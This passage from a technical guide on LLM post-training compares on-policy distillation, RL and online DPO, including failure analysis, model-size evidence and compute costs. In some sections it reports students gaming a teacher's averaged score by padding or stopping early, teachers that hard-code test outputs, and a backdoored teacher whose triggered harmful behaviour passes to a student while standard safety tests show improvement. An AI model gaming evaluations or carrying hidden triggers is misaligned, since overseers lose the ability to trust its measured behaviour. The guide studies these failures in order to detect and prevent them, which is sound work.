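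| Answers cut off at the limit | 2.1% | 4.1% | 99.4% |
| Severely repetitive answers | 0% | 4.2% | 38.0% |

The loss converged as smoothly as in a successful run with another teacher, JustRL-1.5B, and accuracy rose slightly. A team that tracked only loss and accuracy could have mistaken the run for a modest success.

A rough calculation shows how a low loss can hide such a change. The student reaches the length limit in 99.4 per cent of its answers and the teacher in 2.1 per cent. This difference alone requires a KL divergence over whole answers of at least

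$$0.994\log\frac{0.994}{0.021}+0.006\log\frac{0.006}{0.979}\approx 3.8$$

That averages less than 0.0005 per token over 8,160 tokens. The actual divergence was probably larger, but the bound shows that the average per token can be tiny even when the student behaves quite unlike its teacher. A low average per token therefore doesn't rule out the collapse, though a divergence near zero over whole answers would.

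The teacher's bias was visible before training began. Cui and colleagues sampled answers from the untrained student and sorted them into ten groups by the teacher's average score. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the higher-scoring groups contained more correct answers, and their answers were closer in length to the teacher's. With Qwen3-4B, almost no answers were correct even in the top group, and answers in the higher-scoring groups were longer and more repetitive. Teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters caused a similar failure.

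Qwen3-4B rarely writes such text itself, so testing the teacher's own answers would have missed the problem. Sorting a sample of the student's answers before training takes little effort, and measuring length and repetition requires no answer key. The study covered only small models and mathematics, so other tasks may bring out biases that this check doesn't measure.

### Padding and early stopping

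Length can also distort OPD when answers aren't repetitive. Wang and colleagues, who found the strongest of four teachers least useful to a base model, describe two ways a student can raise its average score without reasoning better. The four-token answer from earlier, "It costs 15 dollars", illustrates both. Its tokens scored +0.18, 0, −3.00 and +0.05, for a total of −2.77 and an average of −0.69.

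**Padding** dilutes a bad score. Let A be the total score of the first T₀ tokens, T the length after padding and f the average score of the added tokens. The new average is

$$\bar{a}=\frac{A}{T}+\frac{T-T_0}{T}\,f$$

If the student adds 96 tokens to which the teacher and student assign the same probability, f is 0 for each of them and the average improves from −0.69 to −0.03, although the answer is as wrong as before. Even if each added token lowered the total by 0.01, the average would be −0.04. The score of "15" hasn't changed, but in a program that averages over the tokens of each answer, as Cui and colleagues' did, that token now has a hundredth of the answer's weight instead of a quarter, so the correction almost disappears.

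**Early stopping** keeps a good opening and avoids the risky part. Let a₁ to a_T be the answer's token scores. Stopping after m tokens pays whenever the first m scores have a better average than all T:

$$\frac{a_1+\dots+a_m}{m}>\frac{a_1+\dots+a_T}{T}$$

If the student stops after "It costs", the average is +0.09 before counting the marker that ends the answer, which is also scored. Suppose the student gives the marker a probability of 0.9. If the teacher gives it 0.5, the marker scores −0.59 and the short answer averages −0.14, which is still better than −0.69. If the teacher gives it only 0.01, the average falls to −1.44 and stopping early no longer improves the score. This exploit therefore works only if the teacher gives the end marker a high enough probability at that point.

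Wang and colleagues saw both patterns. When an RL-trained 4-billion-parameter model taught the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B, answers grew longer until they reached the length limit. When an RL-trained 1.7-billion-parameter model taught the base version, answers became extremely short late in training. In both runs, the average score rose while accuracy fell.

### Remedies for a misleading teacher score

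Cui and colleagues' simplest remedy was masking, which excludes answers that reach the length limit from the loss. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, average accuracy on four competition tests rose from 10.2 to 13.2 per cent, although only about a tenth of the sampled answers still contributed to training. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, the average rose by only half a percentage point, and two of the four scores fell.

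A warm-up on example answers prevented the collapse, and the student reached 16.4 per cent. That student was also stronger before OPD began, so the warm-up's advantage over masking isn't entirely due to preventing collapse.

Wang and colleagues instead limited extreme token scores. Clipping replaces any score beyond a fixed limit with that limit. With a limit of −1, the token "15" scores −1 instead of −3, so the student has less to gain from diluting it. Log compression shrinks a score a to sign(a) × log(1 + |a|). This turns −3 into −1.39 and preserves the order of the scores.

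With the smaller RL-trained teacher, compression raised the average over seven tests by 2.3 points and clipping raised it by 0.5. With the larger teacher, clipping raised it by 1.4 points and compression by almost nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that a distant teacher's extreme scores are mostly misleading, so clipping them works better than preserving their order. This is a reasonable guess, but two teachers are too few to establish a rule.

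A verifier, if available, can detect when the teacher is wrong. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, keep a correct answer only if its average score is zero or higher, and a wrong answer only if its average is zero or lower. In the shirt example, "It costs 15 dollars" is wrong and averages −0.69, so they would keep it. They would leave out a correct answer with the same average, because training on it would make that answer less likely.

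This filter raised average mathematics accuracy from 40.7 to 45.9 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter student and from 44.3 to 49.4 for an 8-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter student from the DeepSeek-R1 family gained 4.9 points, and code generation improved by 3.9. Training time rose only from 4.38 to 4.48 hours, because the filter reuses scores that OPD already computes.

The filter discarded 49 per cent of answers in one setting and 68 per cent in the other, including many correct ones. Expected token scores are never positive, and more than 92 per cent of all answers had a negative average, so few correct answers could pass. By this arithmetic, at least three quarters of the remaining answers were wrong. The student therefore learned mainly from mistakes that the teacher had detected.

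The discarded answers still had some value. Training the 8-billion-parameter student only on them raised its score from 26.3 to 43.4 per cent, just below ordinary OPD. Removing only the correct answers with negative scores added 1.0 point, and removing only the wrong answers with positive scores added 1.5 points. Removing both added 5.1 points.

| Remedy | Gain over ordinary OPD, in points | What it requires |
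|---|---|---|
| Masking answers cut off at the limit | 0.5 to 3.1 | Nothing extra |
| Clipping token scores | 0.5 to 1.4 | A limit that suits the teacher and student |
| Log compression | 0.1 to 2.3 | Nothing extra |
| Filtering with a verifier | 3.9 to 5.2 | Answers that a program can check |

The gains come from different models and tests, so comparing them doesn't show which remedy works best. Masking is a sensible default because it adds no overhead, but it can't detect answers that stop too early. A team should therefore plot answer length and the share of cut-off answers from the first step, and investigate a sharp rise or fall in either, even if the loss looks normal.

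### Faults the student inherits

The failures so far come from a teacher that misjudges the student's text, but a student can also fail by imitating its teacher too well. For example, a teacher may have learned during RL to pass coding tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. It gives those tokens a high probability, so OPD makes them more likely in the student, and the divergence falls as the student learns to hard-code outputs too. Masking and clipping don't address this, because the teacher's scores accurately reflect what the teacher would do.

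Even a teacher without such tricks is an imperfect model of good answers, and a student can learn the teacher's imperfections. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call this teacher hacking in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. They used one model as an oracle that defined the ideal behaviour, distilled a teacher from it, and then distilled a student from the teacher. They could then check whether the student moved away from the oracle as it came closer to the teacher.

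That happened when the student trained on a fixed dataset. Generating new answers during training largely prevented it, and Tiapkin and colleagues identify the diversity of the data as the main reason. OPD should therefore be less exposed to this risk than SFT on a fixed set of teacher answers. Semi-OPD, which reuses one set of rollouts, may lose some of this protection. However, fresh data can't correct a fault that the teacher shows everywhere.

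In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's traits, which can include some faults, from text that shows no sign of them. For example, a student can come to prefer owls by training on number sequences from a teacher that prefers owls. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes this as general among models that share the same base parameters, and demonstrates it on seven new tasks.

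A student can pick up its teacher's misalignment through OPD, even though it never trains on the teacher's text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice. They then used each fine-tuned model to teach a copy of the original on harmless prompts. The students became more misaligned under OPD than under SFT, and about as misaligned as when they matched the teacher's full distribution on the teacher's own text.

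The prompts affected how much misalignment passed to the student, and the teacher determined where it appeared. It was strongest in the kind of task on which the teacher had gone wrong, such as giving advice, even when the topic changed. Distilling from an aligned teacher also restored aligned behaviour in a misaligned model. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment, not only on the data's content.

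Traits can pass from teacher to student even in a short run. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used on-policy distillation with teachers that had a favourite animal and students built from the same base model. After 5,024 student samples, every student gave its teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than a matched control did, with median increases of 0.09 to 0.31 depending on the animal. Thinking Machines used about as many rollouts in its single-prompt experiment.

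This conflicts with the usual advice on choosing a teacher. An RL-trained copy of the student is often the easiest teacher to learn from, but it shares the student's base parameters. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models than within the same one. It tested SFT on the teacher's answers, so the difference may be smaller under OPD.

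Ordinary safety tests may miss a fault that a student inherits from its teacher. Song and Zheng describe an experiment with a deliberately corrupted teacher that behaved harmfully only when a prompt contained a trigger. Some of the distillation prompts contained the trigger, and the student learned the harmful behaviour. It also got better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so a standard test would have shown an improvement. Clipping delayed the transfer of this behaviour in some settings but didn't reliably prevent it as training continued.

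All of these experiments deliberately planted the trait, so they don't show how often ordinary teachers pass on serious faults. The risk matters most for pipelines that merge RL-trained specialists, since each specialist may have learned its own exploits. A team should test every teacher for reward hacking before distillation and repeat the tests on the student afterwards. For a known exploit, this takes less work than finding it later in the merged model.

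## Weighing model size

A team with a sound teacher and a sound verifier can use either OPD or RL, and the table in Hugging Face's Playbook uses model size to choose between them. It rates OPD as most effective below 30 billion parameters and RL as best from 20 billion up, where it says the extra capacity lets a model exploit structured rewards. It considers online DPO suitable for any size. Published experiments only partly support these limits. OPD has also worked above 30 billion parameters and RL below 20 billion, and the choice of starting model often mattered more than its size.

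### Qwen3's division of labour

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example of choosing a post-training method by model size. The two flagships, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, went through four stages: SFT on long written-out reasoning, RL on problems that a program could check, SFT to add a mode for short answers, and RL on more than 20 kinds of task. The six smaller models learned from larger teachers, first through SFT on the teachers' answers and then through OPD.

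Two of the models are mixtures of experts, so the table gives their active parameters as well as the total. These are the family's scores in long-reasoning mode:

| Total parameters | Active per token | Route | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | all | Distillation | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| 1.7 billion | all | Distillation | 48.3% | 36.8% |
| 4 billion | all | Distillation | 73.8% | 65.6% |
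| 8 billion | all | Distillation | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| 14 billion | all | Distillation | 79.3% | 70.4% |
| 30 billion | 3 billion | Distillation | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| 32 billion | all | RL | 81.4% | 72.9% |
| 235 billion | 22 billion | RL | 85.7% | 81.5% |

There is no jump where the route changes. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model comes within 2.5 points of the 32-billion-parameter flagship on both tests.

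The developers chose distillation for the smaller models because it saved computation and development effort and gave better results in early experiments. In the 8-billion-parameter comparison where OPD scored higher on AIME 2024, RL raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 42.8 to 55.5 per cent and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 42.0 to 52.9 per cent. OPD reached 65.5 and 60.3 per cent. RL was therefore effective below the Playbook's minimum model size, but OPD worked better when a much stronger teacher was available.

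The published comparison covers only this one size, so it can't show that RL overtakes OPD at 20 or 30 billion parameters. The flagships' training also included some distillation, since an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, generated answers for the first SFT stage. RL then raised the largest model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1 per cent in 170 steps. The Qwen team later used the same two-phase distillation for its smaller image-and-text models, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

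### DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters

An older experiment compared the two approaches near the Playbook's limits. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that RL on the base model Qwen2.5-32B reached 47 per cent on AIME 2024, the score that the DAPO team later tried to reproduce. DeepSeek also fine-tuned a Qwen model of that size on answers from its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and this distilled model scores 72.6 per cent in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) summarises the general finding that the distilled models did better than small models trained directly with the same RL.

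Distillation scored about 26 points higher than RL at a size where the Playbook favors RL. DAPO's improved recipe reached 50 per cent, which closed only a small part of that gap. However, the distillation was SFT on the teacher's text rather than OPD, and the RL began from a base model that had never learned to reason at length. The result shows how much a strong teacher can add, but not what RL could achieve from a better start.

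DeepSeek's own RL run offers the best evidence that size helps. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports applying RL, also without SFT, to a base model with 671 billion parameters, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The final score was 31 percentage points higher than the one DeepSeek reached by applying RL to a model with 32 billion parameters. The two base models also differed in pre-training, so size may explain only part of the difference.

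### Under 2 billion parameters

He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, applied GRPO to two models with 1.5 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the Playbook's minimum. Both were distilled models that already reasoned well. One of the results is JustRL-1.5B, which several of the OPD experiments used as a teacher. The table also includes DeepScaleR, which other researchers had trained with RL from the same R1-Distill-1.5B. The rollout counts are the product of steps, problems per step and rollouts per problem:

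| Model | AIME 2024 | Average of nine maths tests | RL steps | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 29.9% | 37.7% | – | – |
| DeepScaleR, from R1-Distill | 40.2% | 44.9% | 1,750 | 1.8 million |
| JustRL, from R1-Distill | 52.6% | 54.9% | 4,380 | 9.0 million |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 58.8% | 56.7% | – | – |
| JustRL, from OpenMath-Nemotron | 69.7% | 64.3% | 3,440 | 7.0 million |

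Each JustRL run took 32 A800 GPUs about 15 days, or roughly 11,500 GPU hours. JustRL used the same settings for both models and kept them fixed during training, whereas DeepScaleR raised the length limit in three stages, from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. JustRL rewarded only correct final answers and adopted DAPO's higher upper clipping limit, but not its dynamic sampling or length penalty.

The RL run from R1-Distill kept improving for more than 4,000 steps, despite RL's reputation for instability on small models. The model's answers shrank from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000, whereas SmolLM3's brief answers had grown longer. In He and colleagues' tests, adding an explicit length penalty or a more tolerant verifier could make results worse, so a fix that one small model needs may harm another.

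They list 11 RL-trained models with 1.5 or 1.7 billion parameters, including their own two, and every one began as a distilled model. These results show that RL can improve small distilled models, but not that it can replace distillation. RL can also work without prior distillation. Rahman and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, which learned from eight problems, had instead been specialised for mathematics in pre-training.

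The two starting models also show that parameter count is a poor guide to performance. OpenMath-Nemotron scored higher before any RL than R1-Distill did after 4,380 steps, both on AIME 2024 and on the nine-test average. A team that could use either model would have gained more by switching from R1-Distill to OpenMath-Nemotron than by training R1-Distill with RL for 15 days.

Size limits what a very small model can learn, including through distillation. After being taught by much larger models, Qwen3-0.6B scored 10.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and 77.6 per cent on MATH-500, which has easier problems. In RL, such a model would produce few correct rollouts to learn from on AIME-level problems, but many on problems closer in difficulty to MATH-500.

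### From 2 to 14 billion parameters

Few studies apply the same RL recipe to models of several sizes. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does so with models of 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, all trained through SFT to translate between 46 languages. The reward was the average score from two models that estimate a translation's quality without a human translation for comparison, and it was zero if the output was in the wrong language. After GRPO, the researchers averaged each model's weights with those of its SFT version to keep some of the earlier behaviour.

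RL raised quality scores on the WMT24++ test set by 2.9 points at 1 billion parameters, 2.6 at 4 billion and 2.8 at 12 billion. The gain was almost the same across this twelvefold range of sizes, all below the Playbook's minimum.

The researchers then used the finished 12-billion-parameter model to teach the two smaller ones through OPD. The table compares the students with the models that had gone through RL separately. FLORES+ is a second test set, and its scores take a human translation into account:

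| Training | 1B, WMT24++ | 4B, WMT24++ | 1B, FLORES+ | 4B, FLORES+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 76.1 | 83.3 | – | – |
| RL, then averaging | 79.0 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 90.9 |
| OPD after SFT | 77.7 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 90.8 |
| RL and OPD together | 78.3 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 91.0 |
| OPD after RL and averaging | 77.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 90.8 |

On-policy distillation (OPD) came close to separate RL but did not consistently match it. On WMT24++, OPD achieved about 83 per cent of RL's gain for the larger student and 53 per cent for the smaller one. Applying OPD to a student already trained with RL lowered its score at both sizes.

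The WMT24++ comparison is biased toward RL, because the model that graded the translations also supplied half of the reward. The gaps on FLORES+ are smaller, and the 4-billion-parameter OPD student scored slightly higher on a measure of word overlap with the human translation. The safest conclusion is that the methods were nearly equal at 4 billion parameters and that RL was modestly better at 1 billion, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a rule based on size.

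In the Qwen3 result at 8 billion parameters, by contrast, OPD performed much better than RL. The teachers may explain the difference. Qwen3's student had a teacher with at least four times as many parameters and far higher scores in mathematics. The translation teacher was also larger than its students, but it had gained no more from RL than they could gain themselves.

### About 30 billion parameters and above

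If OPD became less effective near 30 billion parameters, students of that size should fall further short of their teachers. For three of the 17 pairs in their study of reused rollouts, Zhao, Fu and colleagues report these averages for ordinary OPD on four competition tests:

| Student | Before OPD | After OPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.0% | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.3% | 44.9% | 62.1% |
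| Nemotron-Cascade-2, 30B | 67.1% | 74.1% | 74.4% |

The largest student nearly matched its teacher, but it also had the easiest task, because the teacher was a mathematics specialist built from the same model and the two models' lists of likely next tokens overlapped by 89 per cent. The result gives no sign of a limit at 30 billion parameters, though it doesn't show that OPD improves with size. Among much larger models, OPD is now a common way to merge specialists, which are usually the same size as the student, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains.

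Little direct comparison supports the claim that online DPO suits models of any size. Kim and colleagues used it with 1.4 and 8 billion parameters, but on different tasks. Sun and colleagues tested RPO, a relative of DPO, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At both sizes, replacing the true judge with a learned reward model lowered performance far more than using fresh answers had raised it. Two sizes can't establish a general rule, but label quality mattered far more than model size in this experiment.

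The next table sets out the starting points and tasks by size. A dash means that none of these studies tested the combination:

| Size | Online DPO | OPD | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2B | Pythia-1.4B: summaries | SFT models: general tasks, translation | Distilled models: mathematics; SFT model: translation |
| 2B to 14B | Instruction-tuned 8B models: chat, mathematics | SFT models: general tasks, translation | Instruction-tuned 3B model: mathematics; distilled 8B model: mathematics, code; SFT models: translation |
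| About 30B | – | SFT model: general tasks; Nemotron-Cascade-2: mathematics | Base model: mathematics; SFT model: reasoning, general tasks |
| Larger | 70B SFT model, with RPO: answers scored by a reward model | Models that merge specialists: mathematics, code, agent tasks | Base and SFT models: mathematics, code, general tasks |

### What the parameter count stands in for

Three other factors tend to change with size, and each gives a more direct reason to choose a method.

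RL needs some correct rollouts, so a model's success rate before RL matters. Larger models usually start with a higher rate, but earlier training can reverse that order. Before RL, R1-Distill-1.5B solved 29.9 per cent of AIME 2024, while DeepSeek's base model, with over 400 times as many parameters, solved 15.6 per cent.

Theory also suggests that the starting policy matters. In the worst-case proofs that Kim and colleagues cite, learning takes a great many samples because the starting policy is unlikely to produce the best answer even once. In such cases, more parameters help only if they make that answer more likely.

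The kind of reward also matters. A 1-billion-parameter translation model can learn from a mediocre translation because it scores higher than a bad one, whereas a mathematics verifier gives no reward for an answer that is nearly right. Even with graded scores, Han and colleagues kept only 12 per cent of their 264,000 candidate prompts, mainly those whose sampled translations varied enough in quality and were neither very good nor very bad on average.

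A team with a small model can nearly always find a better open-weight model to teach it, while the developers of a leading model may have no stronger model to use. This could explain why Qwen3's largest model needed RL. It doesn't explain the use of RL for the 32-billion-parameter flagship, because the 235-billion-parameter model could have taught it. A small model in an unusual field may also lack a suitable teacher, and RL is then the better option if a verifier exists.

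**Rollout compute.** Generating a token takes computation roughly in proportion to the model's active parameters, so RL needs less compute for small models. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters solves a problem 40 per cent of the time, and one with 1.5 billion solves it 5 per cent of the time. In eight attempts, the large model has a 98 per cent chance of producing both correct and wrong answers, and the small model has a 34 per cent chance. If their answers are equally long, the small model still needs only about a seventh as much computation for each useful mixed group. It loses this advantage when its success rate falls below about 0.6 per cent.

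Smaller models need less computation per token, which makes it practical to train them on more rollouts. JustRL's first run used 9.0 million rollouts, compared with the 5.3 million that DeepSeek used for its 671-billion-parameter base model, which needs about 25 times as much computation per token because it has 37 billion active parameters.

Model size alone should therefore rarely determine the choice between OPD and RL. A small model is a good candidate for OPD if it has a much stronger teacher, and for RL if it already solves some of its training problems. RL may achieve more with a larger model, as DeepSeek's results suggest, but the extra capacity doesn't reliably protect against reward hacking.

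### Which size counts in a mixture of experts

A size limit is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. Hugging Face lists a version of gpt-oss with 117 billion parameters, of which 5 billion are active. The table suggests RL for a model with 117 billion parameters and OPD for one with 5 billion, but it doesn't specify whether to count total or active parameters.

Qwen3 doesn't settle how model size should affect the choice of method. The Qwen team used distillation to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and RL to train a 32-billion-parameter dense model, although their total sizes are almost equal. The two differ far more in active parameters, with 3 billion and 32 billion respectively. But Yu and colleagues improved Qwen3-30B-A3B with RL, so having only 3 billion active parameters doesn't rule RL out.

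Neither total nor active parameter count measures ability well. Before post-training, the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model performed about as well as Qwen3's dense 14-billion-parameter model, which has less than half as many total parameters but almost five times as many active ones. A team can use the active count to estimate the computation per rollout and the total count to estimate the memory for the weights. To find out whether the model produces enough correct answers for RL to learn from, the team needs to sample it on their own prompts.

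## Estimating the cost

A team can estimate a run's computation from the sizes of its models and the number and length of its rollouts. With a large teacher, on-policy distillation uses more computation per rollout than RL, so it saves money only if it needs fewer or shorter rollouts. Published savings range from about 2 to 100 times, but the largest figures exclude the cost of training the teacher.

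### What each training step pays for

All three methods use compute to sample rollouts, score them and update the model. Most programs also make one extra forward pass over the rollouts they train on. RL and on-policy distillation programs often use this pass to recompute the model's own probabilities, while online DPO needs it to compute the reference model's probabilities.

A model needs about two operations per parameter to read or write a token, and about six to learn from one. *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* uses the same one-to-three ratio in its estimates. Suppose a program samples n rollouts of L tokens for each prompt and trains on m of them. The cost per prompt is roughly

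$$C\approx L\,\big[\,2n(S+J)+8mS\,\big]$$

S is the number of parameters in the student, and J is the number in the model that scores the rollouts, which is the teacher in OPD and may be a reward model in the other two methods. If a simple program checks the answers, J is zero. The 8 is the sum of six operations for the update and two for the extra pass. For a mixture of experts, S and J count only active parameters.

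The table applies the formula to a student with 8 billion parameters and rollouts of 1,000 tokens. Costs are in trillions of operations per prompt:

| Method | Rollouts sampled | Rollouts trained on | Sampling | Scoring | Extra pass | Update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, verifier | 8 | 8 | 128 | 0 | 128 | 384 | 640 |
| GRPO, 8B reward model | 8 | 8 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 384 | 768 |
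| Online DPO, verifier | 8 | 2 | 128 | 0 | 32 | 96 | 256 |
| Online DPO, 8B reward model | 8 | 2 | 128 | 128 | 32 | 96 | 384 |
| OPD, 32B teacher | 1 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 16 | 48 | 144 |
| OPD, 32B teacher | 4 | 4 | 64 | 256 | 64 | 192 | 576 |

Each rollout takes 144 trillion operations in OPD and 80 trillion in GRPO with a verifier. OPD therefore saves computation only if it needs less than about 56 per cent as many rollout tokens as GRPO.

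Online DPO costs less than GRPO here because it trains on only two of the eight answers. Discarding the other six seems to hurt performance little, since results barely changed when Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct answer with every wrong one.

The formula counts operations, which don't translate directly into hours. A model generates its answer one token at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently, while scoring and updating process many tokens at once. In the prefix experiments, full OPD of an 8-billion-parameter student needed 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations and took 148 hours on eight A100 GPUs. SFT on existing answers needed slightly more operations, 2.2 × 10²⁰, but took only 57 hours. Sampling therefore takes a larger share of the time than of the operations in the table, and teacher scoring takes a smaller share.

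### What has to fit in memory

Training with the Adam optimizer commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, while a frozen model takes two. For the same 8-billion-parameter student, this gives the following minimum in gigabytes:

| Model in memory | GRPO, verifier | Online DPO, 8B reward model | OPD, 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student in training | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Copy that generates rollouts | 16 | 16 | 16 |
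| Reference model | – | 16 | – |
| Reward model or teacher | – | 16 | 64 |
| Total | 144 | 176 | 208 |

GRPO needs another 16 gigabytes of memory if it uses a KL penalty. Every method also needs memory for intermediate results, which grow with the length of the rollouts.

A run may not fit in memory even when there is enough computing power for it. Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, could not fit ordinary OPD on one machine with eight H100 GPUs when student and teacher each had 30 billion parameters. By the same arithmetic, the models alone would take about 600 of the machine's 640 gigabytes. Computation was not the obstacle, because both models were mixtures of experts with only 3 billion active parameters each.

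### Qwen3's tenfold difference

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* contains the best-known direct comparison of costs. Its developers started RL and OPD from the same 8-billion-parameter model. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
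| OPD | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, RL would cost about $36,000 and on-policy distillation about $3,600. These figures exclude the cost of the teacher. The Qwen team was building its larger models anyway, so it could reuse one as a teacher at little extra cost.

RL doesn't always take this much compute, even for a model of this size. *LatentGym* (2026) reports about 1,630 A100 hours for ten RL runs on Qwen3-8B, or about 163 hours each. Across the project, 28 such runs took about 4,530 hours. A budget should therefore cover every setting a team expects to try, as well as the final run.

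GPU time can depend more on the task than on the number of rollouts. *Glasseek* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter search agent with SFT for about 240 GPU hours and then with RL for 1,536. The RL stage used only 12,800 rollouts, or about seven minutes of GPU time each. The first JustRL run, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, used less than five seconds of GPU time per rollout. The search agent's model is only about six times larger, so most of the gap probably comes from its longer rollouts and the time spent waiting for search results.

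### Recomputing the saving over more SFT

Thinking Machines compared OPD with continued SFT as ways to raise an 8-billion-parameter model from 60 to 70 per cent on AIME 2024. It estimated these numbers of operations:

| Stage | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Initial SFT on 400,000 examples | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 8.5 × 10²⁰ |
| More SFT, up to 2 million examples | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| OPD instead of more SFT | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ |

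The OPD figures fit the cost formula. A 32-billion-parameter teacher needs 64 billion operations to score a token, so 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations are enough to score about 1.3 billion tokens. The formula gives the same number of operations for the student on that many tokens, leaving out the extra pass. Thinking Machines' program doesn't need that pass because it saves the probabilities computed during sampling.

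The company derives three savings from the table, which differ in how they count the teacher:

- **9 times.** OPD needs 1.66 × 10²⁰ operations in total, against 1.5 × 10²¹ for the student's additional SFT. This assumes that someone else has already paid for the teacher's example answers.
- **18 times.** This is the company's estimate in GPU hours. Leaving out the teacher's scoring, which runs efficiently in parallel, gives the same ratio.
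- **30 times.** If the team must also pay the teacher to write the additional answers, SFT needs 4.9 × 10²¹ operations.

All three comparisons include only the cost after the initial SFT. The second row of the table is four times the first, so it appears to cover only the extra 1.6 million examples. If a team also has to run the initial SFT on the first 400,000, the saving shrinks to about 3.4 times when the example answers are free and 4.4 times when they are not.

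Thinking Machines extrapolated the SFT side of the comparison. It trained on 400,000 examples and extended the trend to estimate that 2 million would bring the score to 70 per cent. If progress slowed before then, SFT would cost more than estimated and OPD would save more. The company also estimated the cost of RL rather than measuring it, judging Qwen3's GPU hours to be roughly equal to the cost of the extrapolated SFT run.

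The company got its OPD score by training with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which gave slightly better results than Qwen3-32B, but calculated the cost as if it had used Qwen3-32B. With the 8B teacher, the saving would be about fifteenfold instead of ninefold.

Using free example answers may also lower accuracy. Thinking Machines used a public dataset written by another model, QwQ-32B. Wu and colleagues tested a similar combination, using SFT on QwQ-32B's answers and then OPD from Qwen3-32B. The student reached 65.0 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 68.5 per cent when Qwen3-32B supplied both the answers and the scores.

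### Who pays for the teacher

Thinking Machines also reports that OPD needed 50 to 100 times less computation than RL in an experiment where it trained a model with RL and then distilled the result into the original model. OPD took 7 to 10 times fewer updates, and each update took less computation because it could use shorter rollouts and smaller batches. RL had to train at nearly the full answer length because the model lost reward when it ran out of space to finish its answer.

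The saving doesn't count the compute for the RL run that produced the teacher. Suppose that run takes 100 units, so distillation takes 1 or 2. A team that needs one model and has no teacher would use 101 or 102 units to do both, and end up with roughly the model it already had after RL.

If the same teacher can train ten students, the total is 110 to 120 units, about 8 to 9 times less than the 1,000 units for ten separate RL runs. This estimate is optimistic for students built from different base models, because the company's teacher and student shared one. The company needed much larger batches when the teacher's answers were further from what the student could already write.

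A team gets the full saving when a suitable teacher already exists, for example because another developer has published one. If the team instead trains ten specialists with RL and merges them through OPD, the merging is cheap, but the team still pays for ten RL runs.

### Cheaper versions of the same methods

**Semi-online DPO** saves time but not operations, because the program can generate the answers for several updates at once. Little accuracy is lost if the interval between refreshes is short. Lanchantin and colleagues expect the time saved to grow with the interval and the model's size, but they didn't measure it. Easier engineering alone may justify using the method. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) used it for a protein-design model because fully online training would have needed much more infrastructure.

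**Prefix distillation** trains on only the opening part of each rollout and stops generating there. These are the results of *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* for Qwen3-8B-Base with Qwen3-8B as the teacher:

| Tokens per rollout | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Operations | Hours on eight A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | 44.2% | 48.8% | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 148.3 |
| Limit grows by 256 per step | 44.0% | 48.3% | 7.5 × 10¹⁹ | 53.0 |
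| 2,048 | 39.2% | 40.0% | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 9.8 |
| 256 | 30.8% | 35.5% | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 |

The paper's largest saving, a factor of 47, applies only to reaching about 23 per cent on AIME 2024, early in training. Matching full OPD required a limit on rollout length that grew during training, which cut operations by a factor of 2.4 and time by a factor of 2.8. A short limit can also harm a small student. Qwen3-1.7B-Base's GPQA score fell from 11 to about 1 per cent with 256 to 1,024 tokens per rollout, but rose to 24 per cent with the growing limit.

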